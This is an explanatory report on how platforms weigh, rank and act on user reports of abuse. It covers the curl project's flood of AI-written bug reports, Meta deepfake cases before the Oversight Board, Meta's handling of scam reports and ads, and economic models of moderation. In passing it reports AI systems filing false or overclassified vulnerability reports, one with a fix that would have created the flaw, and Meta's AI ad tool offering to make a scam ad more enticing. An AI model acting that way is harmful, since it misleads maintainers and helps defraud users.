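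A simulation tested Detective on a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people, with 25 new stories a day and a fact-checker who could review five of them. Detective performed almost as well as a system that had been told which stories were fake. It worked even when most users were hostile, but those users were wrong 90% of the time, which made their reports almost as informative as an expert's. A real attacker can build a good record with easy, accurate reports and then use it to make one false report credible.

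*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tries to deal with such mixed records, in a setting where AI agents report one another. In its basic version, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer's reputation score starts at 2/3, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the score falls to 1/2, and the next report no longer triggers a check unless someone else also complains. If false reports count three times as much as valid ones, an agent that is right half the time settles at a score of 0.25. The strictest version increases the penalty with each further false report, so the score of anyone who mixes true and false reports keeps falling.

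Such a rule suits people who report often. Victims of a sexual deepfake or a romance scam may file only one report in their lives, so the system can only treat them as average reporters. Experienced reporters may also be taken more seriously when they present the same evidence. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) compared pairs of similar reports about software flaws that had received different outcomes on HackerOne, a site where companies and projects collect such reports. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in about 60% of pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This doesn't prove bias, because the reporters with higher reputations may have explained the flaws more clearly.

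Poor decisions by the platform itself create a worse problem. If someone correctly reports a synthetic persona and the platform rejects the report, it will give their next report less weight. Systems that use the crowd's verdict as the standard have a similar weakness. In Community Notes, users of X rate corrections to posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of that system, warns that judging contributors by their agreement with the consensus can change what they report. It proposes weighting them by the consistency of their past ratings instead.

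Fake profiles are difficult for any of these methods to handle. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an earlier study of LinkedIn, which found that only a few users had a lasting ability to spot fake accounts. In an experiment with 695 people, Kohno, Redmiles and Wang (2024) found that participants' judgments of whether a LinkedIn profile was artificial depended on the identity of the person shown, whether the participant shared that identity, and which parts of the profile they saw. False reports based on such judgments would fall more heavily on some groups than on others, even without a coordinated campaign.

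### Machine-written reports: the curl project

Language models have made it easy to write a report that looks expert. The best-documented case comes from software security rather than social media. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations. For years the project paid a reward, or bug bounty, to people who reported security flaws through HackerOne.

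During 2025, AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist took up more and more of the curl team's time. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, counted twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, none of them confirmed. In January, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, seven arrived within sixteen hours. LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies Stenberg had already tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which worked a little.

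The curl project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Reports became less frequent, although Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 February that some AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox. GitHub turned out to be unsuitable, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

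Then the reports improved. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. About 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, which matched or beat the level before AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Better models are probably a large part of the explanation, not just the end of the bounty, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

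Better reports did not reduce the team's work. In late May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and it had to verify every plausible report, fix the flaw and explain it to the public. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was working more than ever and worried about his colleagues. In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote in later posts, including *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), that the maintainers had recovered and knew of no harm by the end of the break. But a report that arrived afterward revealed a flaw serious enough for the project to bring its October release forward, and the break would have delayed that report if it had come earlier.

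Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Early in November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had joined voluntarily, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged the reports high in quality but thought the service classified far too many issues as vulnerabilities.

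Curl's first crisis, the junk reports, would be easier for a platform to solve than the flood of valid ones, because junk can be filtered out or made unprofitable. Valid reports need people or software to check them, and a platform without enough of either will underrespond even if nobody has behaved badly. Abuse reports are also harder to check than security reports, because a few commands can often demonstrate a flaw in code, but nobody can run a test that proves a stranger's profile is fake.

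### The cost of acting too readily

Whether a report justifies a ban depends on how much harm a wrongful ban does compared with leaving an abusive account up. If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm, a platform should ban only when it is more than 90% sure the account is abusive. With a single flag, the probability of abuse is only 17%, which is far too low for a ban but may well be enough to have someone look at the account.

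Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. A week later it rejected their appeal and told them they could not appeal again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting to describe their case and that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

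Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. That makes these cases poor evidence against the new system, and they are not known to have begun with user reports. But 13% fewer mistakes is a modest gain. If staff were wrong in 10% of removals, the new tools would still be wrong in 8.7%.

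Since January 2025 Meta has relied more on user reports for less severe violations, so the quality of those reports, and of the review that follows, matters more. When both fail, people depend on appeals. In the second half of 2025, Snap reinstated about 7% of the accounts whose owners appealed, and 23% of the appealed accounts it had locked for spam. An outside body can help only if it sees the evidence, but according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content behind the decision in the vast majority of account suspensions the Centre reviews.

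## How Meta ranked reported deepfakes for review

Companies seldom publish what happened to an individual report, but the Oversight Board describes the history of each case in its decisions. The Board rules on disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta set it up in 2020, and ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update* reported that it had 21 members in 2024. It is independent of Meta but ultimately depends on the company's money, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*.

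Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on a post, but the Board's policy recommendations aren't binding, and Meta only has to respond to them within 60 days. By December 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board can't hear every appeal, so it picks cases that could affect many users or that raise important questions about Meta's rules. Its decisions therefore can't be used to estimate how often Meta mishandles reports, but they are unusually good evidence of how Meta mishandles them.

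### The councillor's video

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album attacking a Labour councillor in Scotland. The caption accused her of tax evasion without offering evidence. An apparently real photograph showed her and several other women at a protest against the far right, and named them. A short video, apparently made with AI, showed her saying something she had never said, that refugees were welcome even if they raped "our women", because white people did that too. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes the video as realistic, though the sound did not quite match her face. The album drew more than 5,000 views and 50 comments.

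The councillor and one other user reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed it. The other user then appealed to the Board. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), the councillor told the Board that she had tried several times to get the video taken down and had gone to law enforcement.

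Meta's specialists examined the video only after the Oversight Board took up the case, and they decided to leave it up. The Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) gives their reasons. Meta removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults who report it themselves, but does not do this for adult public figures. The specialists read the remark about rape as a claim about some refugees, which the hate speech rules allow. None of Meta's Trusted Partners, outside organisations that warn it of emerging risks, had flagged the video as false and likely to contribute to imminent harm. The specialists also thought it did not need an AI label, because it was satirical, had drawn little engagement and had not appeared during an election or a crisis.

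On 17 September 2026, ten months after the user posted the video, the Board ordered Meta to remove it. A majority found it broke the rules on hateful conduct by accusing refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech required a higher threshold. The Board agreed with Meta that the video did not break the bullying rule, because the councillor was a public figure.

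Both users had therefore reported the video under a rule it did not break. Meta says it also assesses reported content under its other rules, so such a report can still lead to the right outcome, but only if Meta assesses it properly, which it did not do with the councillor's report.

On the same day, the Board ruled on a video of a young Muslim woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Someone had altered the footage so that she appeared to claim a new official health role, work out at a gym and give advice on eating while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated imagery did not cover invented conduct. The Board found that the video broke the bullying policy and ordered its removal, according to Bot Mutiny's account of *The Guardian*'s coverage.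 Altered videos and images mocking the woman had drawn tens of millions of views online.

### Why nobody looked

Meta's reviewers cannot read every report, so software ranks the reports. It considers how severe the suspected violation is, how far the post is likely to spread and how probable it is that the post breaks a rule. A simple version multiplies the three:

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected further views

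Suppose five reports arrive in an hour and a reviewer has time for three. The figures below are invented, and severity runs from 1 to 10.

| Reported item | Probability of a violation | Severity | Expected further views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a beating, spreading fast | 0.6 | 9 | 40,000 | 216,000 |
| Racist meme on a popular page | 0.4 | 4 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Threat against a school | 0.5 | 10 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
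| Deepfake of a local councillor | 0.3 | 5 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Insult in a comment | 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 | 400 |

The reviewer checks the top three reports. An hour later the deepfake is still in fourth place or lower, because three new reports score at least 15,000. Its priority also falls while it waits, because most of its audience has seen it after a day. If only 500 views remain, its priority drops to 750. No reviewer ever checks the deepfake, even though nobody decided that the report was wrong.

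The system does well by its own measure. The three items the reviewer checks account for 97% of the total priority, and reviewing reports in order of arrival would usually cover less. But the formula treats every view as equally harmful, even though 5,000 views among a councillor's own voters may do her more damage than 50,000 elsewhere.

A reviewer with time for a fourth report would reach the deepfake in the first hour. The reviewer would also reach it if the software recognised that the person in the video had filed the report, and raised the probability of a violation from 0.3 to 0.7. The deepfake's priority would then rise to 17,500, putting it in third place, but the threat against the school would go unread. Any rule that moves deepfakes up the list will leave other reports unread unless the company also adds reviewing time.

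Low reach probably counted against the councillor's report in a similar way. A public comment in her case, published in the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentários públicos*, asked Meta to have a human quickly review reports of synthetic content showing named people, even if the post had little engagement.

In an earlier case, a time limit kept a report from being reviewed, as ranking does in the invented queue. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women. A user reported one of its posts, a nude picture resembling an Indian public figure, as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Closing unread reports keeps a backlog from growing, but it also makes the shortage of reviewers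 harder to see. The Board was concerned about the practice, especially for sexual images, and thought Meta should assess its risks. It did not yet have enough information to judge how Meta used automatic closing in general.

Meta's outside fact-checkers have had the same problem. In another Oversight Board case, they never got to a manipulated video because their queue had too many posts.

Expected spread does not explain how Meta handled a gambling video that a Facebook user posted in September 2024, with a fake Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer. An imitation of his voice promised that players of an online game could earn more than a teacher or a bus driver, but the download link led to a different game. The video drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 reports from different users, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*. Meta's systems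 did not prioritize the report that led to the Board's case or the appeal that followed.

With that audience, the video would have ranked high in the hypothetical queue unless the software rated a violation as very unlikely or not at all serious. It may also have ranked low because ordinary reviewers could not apply the relevant rule. Meta lets only specialised teams remove posts that create a fake persona or imitate a famous person to defraud people.

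Meta had another chance to catch the video. Someone had paid to promote the post as an advertisement, and Meta disabled the advertisement for breaking its advertising rules. This did not trigger a check of the post itself, which stayed up. (Meta has also limited its enforcement against scams to protect revenue.)

The councillor's album drew more reports per view than the Ronaldo video, one per 2,500 views compared with roughly one per 12,000. A system that used only total reports would not have detected this difference. However, the album's rate is very uncertain because it is based on two reports, one of them from the councillor herself.

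### What a reviewer could have changed

After the Board took up these cases, Meta's specialists reviewed the posts and still left some of them up, so unread reports are only part of the problem.

| Deepfake | Reports | Meta's first response | Decision of Meta's specialists after the Board took up the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude image of an Indian public figure | at least 1 | closed the report and the appeal automatically | removed it |
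| Ronaldo gambling video | more than 50 | gave the report and the appeal no priority | removed it |
| Sexualised video of a private woman | 2 | left it up and did not review the appeal | left it up for adults only |
| Video of the Scottish councillor | 2 | gave the reports and the appeals no priority | left it up without a label |

The Board found that all four should come down. If Meta's specialists had seen the first two when users reported them, they would presumably have removed them months earlier. For the private woman and the councillor, a quicker review would only have led to the wrong decision sooner, at least by the Board's reading of the rules.

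In September 2025, a user posted an eight-second sexualised video on Instagram of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, a Meta system that looks for posts likely to harm someone and go viral flagged the video but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it a few days later. One of them told the Oversight Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent, according to the Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*.

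Meta told the Board that it had no indication that the video showed a real person, because the woman shown had not reported it. Its ban on non-consensual intimate imagery requires some sign that consent is missing, such as a report from the woman herself, a vengeful caption, or confirmation from the police or the media. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes the Board's conclusion that self-reporting is the only workable option for people who are not public figures, but this woman had already closed her account.

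The councillor reported her own video, but Meta gives extra weight to a report from the person depicted in manipulated imagery only when that person is a private individual. The woman on Instagram was a private individual, but a friend reported the video. Meta's rules discounted both reports, even though each came from someone with good reason to know that the video was fake.

News coverage can do more for a victim than a user report. In its 2024 decision, the Oversight Board also considered an AI-made nude image of an American public figure. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical image and added it to a matching bank, a database that converts each banned image into a string of data, or hash, and uses it to remove copies automatically. The bank removed the picture when another user posted it. Meta had not added the Indian woman's image to the bank. When the Board asked why, Meta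 said it had relied on media reports to add the American one, and it then added the Indian image too. A victim without press coverage would have to find and report each copy separately.

### The recommendations and Meta's answers

In the Ronaldo case, the Board asked Meta to let ordinary reviewers enforce the rule against fake personas, using a list of signs such as speech that does not match the lips. Meta had told the Board that reviewers in different regions might understand "fake persona" differently, and that specialists needed to check whether a celebrity had really endorsed a product. Meta formally answered in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that it was "assessing feasibility". It was working on tools, including face matching, to help reviewers find fake celebrity endorsements at scale.

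Meta has some reason to be cautious, because a reviewer who mistakes a genuine advertisement for a fake removes it and may penalise its owner. But the Board argued that celebrities and their sponsors have other protection against mistakes, through contacts at Meta or an extra layer of review. It also thought that ordinary reviewers could have handled a fake as obvious as the Ronaldo video.

The Board's 2024 recommendations concerned the wording of Meta's rules. Meta banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop", and the Board wanted it to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term. The Board also wanted Meta to treat evidence that an image was AI-generated as a sign that consent was missing. In June 2026 it repeated both requests about wording and asked Meta to adopt a similar sign of missing consent, so Meta had evidently not made the changes the Board wanted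 in the previous two years.

The June decision added two proposals about reporting. The first would let users name trusted friends or relatives whose reports of intimate imagery would count as the user's own. This would have helped the woman with the closed account if she had named her friend in time. The second would have Meta add AI-generated sexual impersonation to its reporting forms as a separate category and make those forms available worldwide. Engadget reported that only residents of Texas and Florida had a form at the time that listed deepfake intimate imagery as a reason for reporting.

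In September the Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rise of AI-generated content. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine recommendations across the two cases. The one most relevant to triage is that Meta should prioritise AI content when users report it, as Bell (2026) summarises it in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*. The Board also wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and a ban on deepfakes that show private individuals doing or saying things they never did. Meta promised to comply with the ruling on the campaigner's video within seven days and to review the recommendations and respond to them, for which it had 60 days, until 16 November.

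To prioritize reported AI content, Meta first has to know which reports concern it. Meta mostly relies on watermarks and metadata, and the Ronaldo video had neither. A reporting category for deepfakes would let users identify them, though many would guess wrong. The people depicted can judge much better, because they know what they said and did. Prioritizing their reports, once the platform has confirmed who they are, would probably take less of the reviewers' time than prioritizing every post that someone suspects is AI.

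The Board had also proposed labelling, a less drastic remedy than removal. In March 2026, after a case about an AI-generated video of war damage in Haifa, it asked Meta to apply its "High Risk" labels far more often. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* recommended clearer ways for software and ordinary reviewers to pass such posts to the teams that label them. A majority wanted the same label for the councillor's video if it had not broken the hate speech rules. Labels need less certainty than removals because a mistake harms the poster less, but a person or software still has to examine the post first.

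### Waiting for a report

Meta began relying more on user reports in January 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that the company would wait for someone to report a post before acting on less severe violations. Its software would still search for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta had been removing millions of items a day, and Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

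Kaplan's list of severe violations left out bullying and hate speech, the violations at issue in the councillor's case. Under the new policy, enforcement against these usually starts with a report. The change could in principle help people who report, because software that flags fewer minor violations leaves reviewers more time to read complaints. But users had reported the Indian woman's image and the Ronaldo video before the change, and no one read those reports either. The councillor's case shows that reports were still going unread in November 2025. The Board picked these few cases for their importance, so they cannot show whether the problem has become more or less common.

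If Meta's newer AI systems could assess every report cheaply, the hypothetical queue would have no shortage of review capacity, and the deepfake in fourth place would be reviewed within the hour. But the systems would not have helped the councillor if Meta had told them to interpret the rules as its specialists did.

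## Scam reports at Meta and the cost of acting on them

Meta's safety staff estimated how often the company failed to act on valid reports about fraudsters who contact people by private message. The estimate comes from internal documents that Horwitz (2025) described in Reuters articles in November and December.

### Fraud by private message

The staff estimated that by 2023, users of Facebook and Instagram were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, or about five million a year. The company hoped to reduce that share to 75%, which at the same volume would have meant handling 25,000 valid reports a week correctly instead of 4,000.

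This measures underresponse more directly than Snap's rate of action on impersonation reports does, because Meta's staff counted only valid reports. It is still an estimate, now three years old, and it doesn't separate reports nobody read from reports someone read and misjudged.

A report also counts as valid only if Meta's rules cover what happened. In late 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as large technology companies. If users' reports were similar to the police's, a count of valid reports would leave out many real frauds.

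In October 2024 hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force. They posted that she had made a fortune in cryptocurrency and offered her friends the same opportunity. She reported the account several times and asked her friends to report it too. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former army officer she had once worked with told her he had lost C$40,000 (about US$28,000). At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down. The reports came from the account's owner and people who knew her, so they were about as reliable as reports can be.

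In 2022 Meta classed scam advertisements as "low severity", and its staff noted a "lack of investment" in detecting scams automatically. Meta then laid off employees and told safety staff to limit their use of its computing resources, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had since substantially expanded the staff working on scam advertising.

Reports of message scams would also rank low in a queue ordered by expected further views, because the only reader of a private message has already seen it. But the sender may be writing to thousands of other people. In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week. A report of one such message could help expose the whole network, but a ranking based on the message's own audience doesn't take that into account.

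Even if Meta had handled every report correctly, it would have missed most scams. In December 2024 Meta estimated that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day outside paid advertising. At 100,000 valid reports a week, that is one report for every 1.5 million attempts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and the attempts include Marketplace listings and hoax dating profiles as well as messages.

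### Scam advertisements

Most of the Reuters series concerns paid ads, which raise a different problem because Meta earns money from them directly. Late in 2024, the company projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it. Oakes reports in *If you make $5bn a year from scam ads* that a Meta executive later put the figure at 3% to 4% of annual advertising revenue, which is at least $5 billion.

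Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans only those it rates at 95% or higher. Suspected scammers below that level can keep advertising but must pay more. Advertisers compete in auctions, so the surcharge, which Meta calls a "penalty bid", makes it harder for suspects to win. Meta sells fewer scam advertisements but earns more from each one. Stone said that tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue.

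In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisements also counted toward the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. It could make that 2.8-point cut within the 0.15% limit only if other advertisers bought most of the freed space, which is plausible in an auction.

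Meta left some advertisers active after users complained about them. One employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked. Meta blocked small advertisers for promoting financial fraud only after flagging them at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

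Meta gave extra protection to accounts run by its large Chinese advertising agencies. When software flagged one of their advertisements, Meta left it up until a human had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Horwitz used resellers with access to such accounts to place advertisements that asked people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's AI tool offered him ten versions that were more enticing, with AI-generated people and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them, but his own version still reached more than 20,000 users.

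During the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The team's rapid progress suggests that a lack of technology was not the main obstacle.

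### Why a fall in reports is hard to interpret

In reply to the first Reuters article, Stone said that Meta had reduced user reports of scam advertisements by 58% worldwide in 18 months. This does not address the 2023 finding, which was about messages and the share of valid reports that Meta mishandled. The fall in reports could also mean either that people saw fewer scam advertisements or that they recognised or reported fewer of those they saw.

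A 58% fall in scam reports could mean that people saw 58% fewer scams. It could also mean that they saw 30% fewer and were 40% less likely to report those they recognised, which would also leave 42% of the earlier number of reports (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). More convincing AI-made endorsements would lower the number too, by making scams harder to recognise. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much anyone should celebrate a decline in reports when Meta fails to act on so many valid ones.

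Meta's tests of penalty bids may be better evidence than the worldwide figure, which has no comparison group. If the company compared similar groups of users over the same period, any general loss of faith in reporting would have affected both groups, so fewer reports in one would suggest fewer scams. Reviewers could also measure scams without relying on user reports by checking a random sample of the advertisements people see.

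A company can also improve a measure of a problem without reducing the problem to the same degree. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the search terms people in Japan used to find scams in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Stone pointed out that the deleted scams also disappeared from the platform, but scams that people were unlikely to search for remained.

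### What a 95% threshold implies

A company that wants to keep its losses as low as possible can work out when to ban an advertiser. Let *p* be the probability that the advertiser is a fraud, *M* the loss from leaving a fraud active, and *W* the loss from banning an honest business. Leaving the advertiser alone has an expected cost of *pM*, and a ban has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. The ban pays when

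*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *W*/*M* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

At a threshold of 95%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Meta therefore acted as if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a missed fraud. This ratio is an inference from the threshold and does not appear in the documents Horwitz describes. Among 100 advertisers who each had a 94% chance of being frauds, a company with this threshold would leave about 94 frauds active to spare about six honest businesses.

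Besides concern for honest businesses, another possible reason for a high threshold is lost revenue. When Meta bans an advertiser, it loses what that advertiser would have spent, whether or not the advertiser is a fraud. If this lost revenue is *R*, and *W* now covers only the other costs of a wrongful ban, the condition becomes *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *R*. The table shows which combinations of *R* and *W* lead to a threshold of 95%.

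| Revenue lost through any ban, as a share of the loss from a missed fraud | How many times worse a wrongful ban is than a missed fraud |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

In the last row, the company cares no more about a wrongful ban than about a missed fraud, and it sets a high threshold to avoid losing revenue. Outsiders can't tell from the threshold alone which row describes Meta.

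Meta has a reasonable argument for caution. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business, as the Hansons' case shows, and a company that can charge suspects more has less need to ban them on weaker evidence. But *M* includes only the company's loss from a missed fraud, and the victims bear most of the harm. Suppose a missed fraud costs its victims 1 unit and the company 0.1, while a wrongful ban costs the company 1.9. The company's threshold for a ban is then 1.9/(1.9 + 0.1), or 95%. If the company had to bear the victims' loss instead of its own 0.1, the threshold would fall to 1.9/2.9, or about 66%.

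User reports could help an advertiser's score reach the threshold. A score of 80% means the odds that the advertiser is a fraud are 4 to 1. If frauds are five times as likely as honest businesses to draw a certain kind of complaint, one such complaint raises the odds to 20 to 1, or just over 95%. If the company ignores the complaint, the score stays at 80% and the advertiser remains active.

### Who pays for review

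Meta pays to review a report, but the benefit goes mostly to the person who would otherwise have lost money. Suppose each review costs $5 and one report in ten is valid. Finding a valid report then costs $50, and society gains if acting on it prevents more than $50 of losses on average. The Canadian officer lost as much as 5,600 reviews would cost. Finding 100,000 valid reports a week would cost $260 million a year, about 0.16% of Meta's 2024 revenue. These costs are invented, but they show how a company could afford reviews that are worthwhile for users and still have no financial reason to do them.

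In *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2022), the economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán argued that a platform tightens moderation only until the extra cost equals the extra benefit to the company. He considered user engagement the main benefit, because people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements.

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, modelled how platforms funded by advertising and by subscriptions choose what to remove. In their model, users are spread evenly along a scale of extremeness from 0 to 1. A user at point *x* gains α*x* from posting, so more extreme users gain more. Each user also gains *v* from reading, minus a loss for every post more extreme than their own. The platform removes every post above a cutoff, and the users who posted them leave. A platform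 funded by advertising earns the same amount from every user who stays.

In this model, an advertising platform moderates only if α is less than √(2*v*), meaning users care enough about reading compared with posting. It then sets its cutoff at √(2*v*). A subscription platform moderates in fewer cases but more strictly, with a cutoff of √(2*v*/3). For example, if *v* is 0.32 and α is 0.2, the advertising platform removes the most extreme 20% of the scale. It loses those users but gains moderate ones, and its audience grows from 57% to 80% of potential users. The subscription platform removes the top 54%.

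Liu and colleagues also found that an advertising platform that moderates is less strict than would be best for society. It may not benefit from more accurate moderation technology, because greater accuracy can shrink its audience. They checked the model against the written policies of 103 social media platforms. The only two that did not moderate relied mainly on subscriptions. This fits the model but is weak support for it.

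Scams probably give a platform even less reason to act than the extreme posts in this model. The model's users recognise what they dislike and stay away, whereas people don't notice a successful scam until later. Scam advertisers also pay the platform. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a closer case, a marketplace whose operator labels sellers as good or bad. The operator earns more when it labels more bad sellers as good, because those sellers then sell more. Beyond a certain error rate, buyers stop trusting the labels and revenue falls to zero. In practice trust would probably fade more gradually, which would give a company some warning and perhaps less reason to keep far from the limit.

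### Does acting on reports pay?

In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) measured how acting on reports of hate speech affects the time people spend on Twitter. He collected 6,000 tweets, 98% of them with slurs about disability, and reported a random half. The unreported half served as a comparison group, which the NATO centre's tests of fake accounts lacked.

Reporting made a tweet 66% more likely to disappear within three weeks, but the increase was only 1.4 percentage points, from about 2.1% to 3.5%. Twitter told him it had found violations by another 6.6% of the accounts he reported, but he could see no penalty. It may have locked some of those accounts temporarily. The people who posted the tweets did not become significantly less active or less hateful. The people they replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten more minutes a week, and 13% more when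 the tweet was an attack.

On this evidence, helping the targets of abuse can bring in advertising revenue without driving away the abusers. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. If reporting led to penalties for roughly 8% more of the abusers, and only those abusers' targets changed their behaviour, the targets would have had to more than double their time on Twitter to raise the average by 10%.

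Hiding abuse from everyone seems to reduce revenue. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from half of them for six weeks. That half spent 9% less time on Facebook, saw 27% fewer advertisements there, and spent more time on other sites. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments. They may not have enjoyed it, since there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one.

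The results of the two experiments are compatible because most people who see an insult are not its target. A platform that wants people's attention has a reason to act when the target complains, but less reason to look for abuse that only entertains or annoys bystanders. Neither experiment studied fraud. A scam victim who loses savings may leave the platform for good, while someone who scrolls past a scam has little reason to leave.

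Users put little pressure on platforms to moderate more. Twitter acted on 3.6% or 9.1% of hateful tweets, depending on how strictly one defines hate. Jiménez-Durán told 3,000 American Twitter users one figure or the other, and both groups wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week. Their median guess beforehand had been 36%, far above either figure. Annoying advertisements don't drive many people away either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, hid 82% of the advertisements that some Facebook users would have seen, and those users spent only 6% more time there.

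Advertisers have more reason to care, at least about what appears beside their own names. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) found across six studies, including two large field experiments, that removing harmful comments improved ads' performance, including sales per dollar spent. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, warned in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) that distrust makes advertising less effective for every advertiser. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, partly because these scams risked upsetting advertisers. Individual victims, such as a retired couple deceived by someone posing as a soldier, did not have that influence over Meta's priorities.

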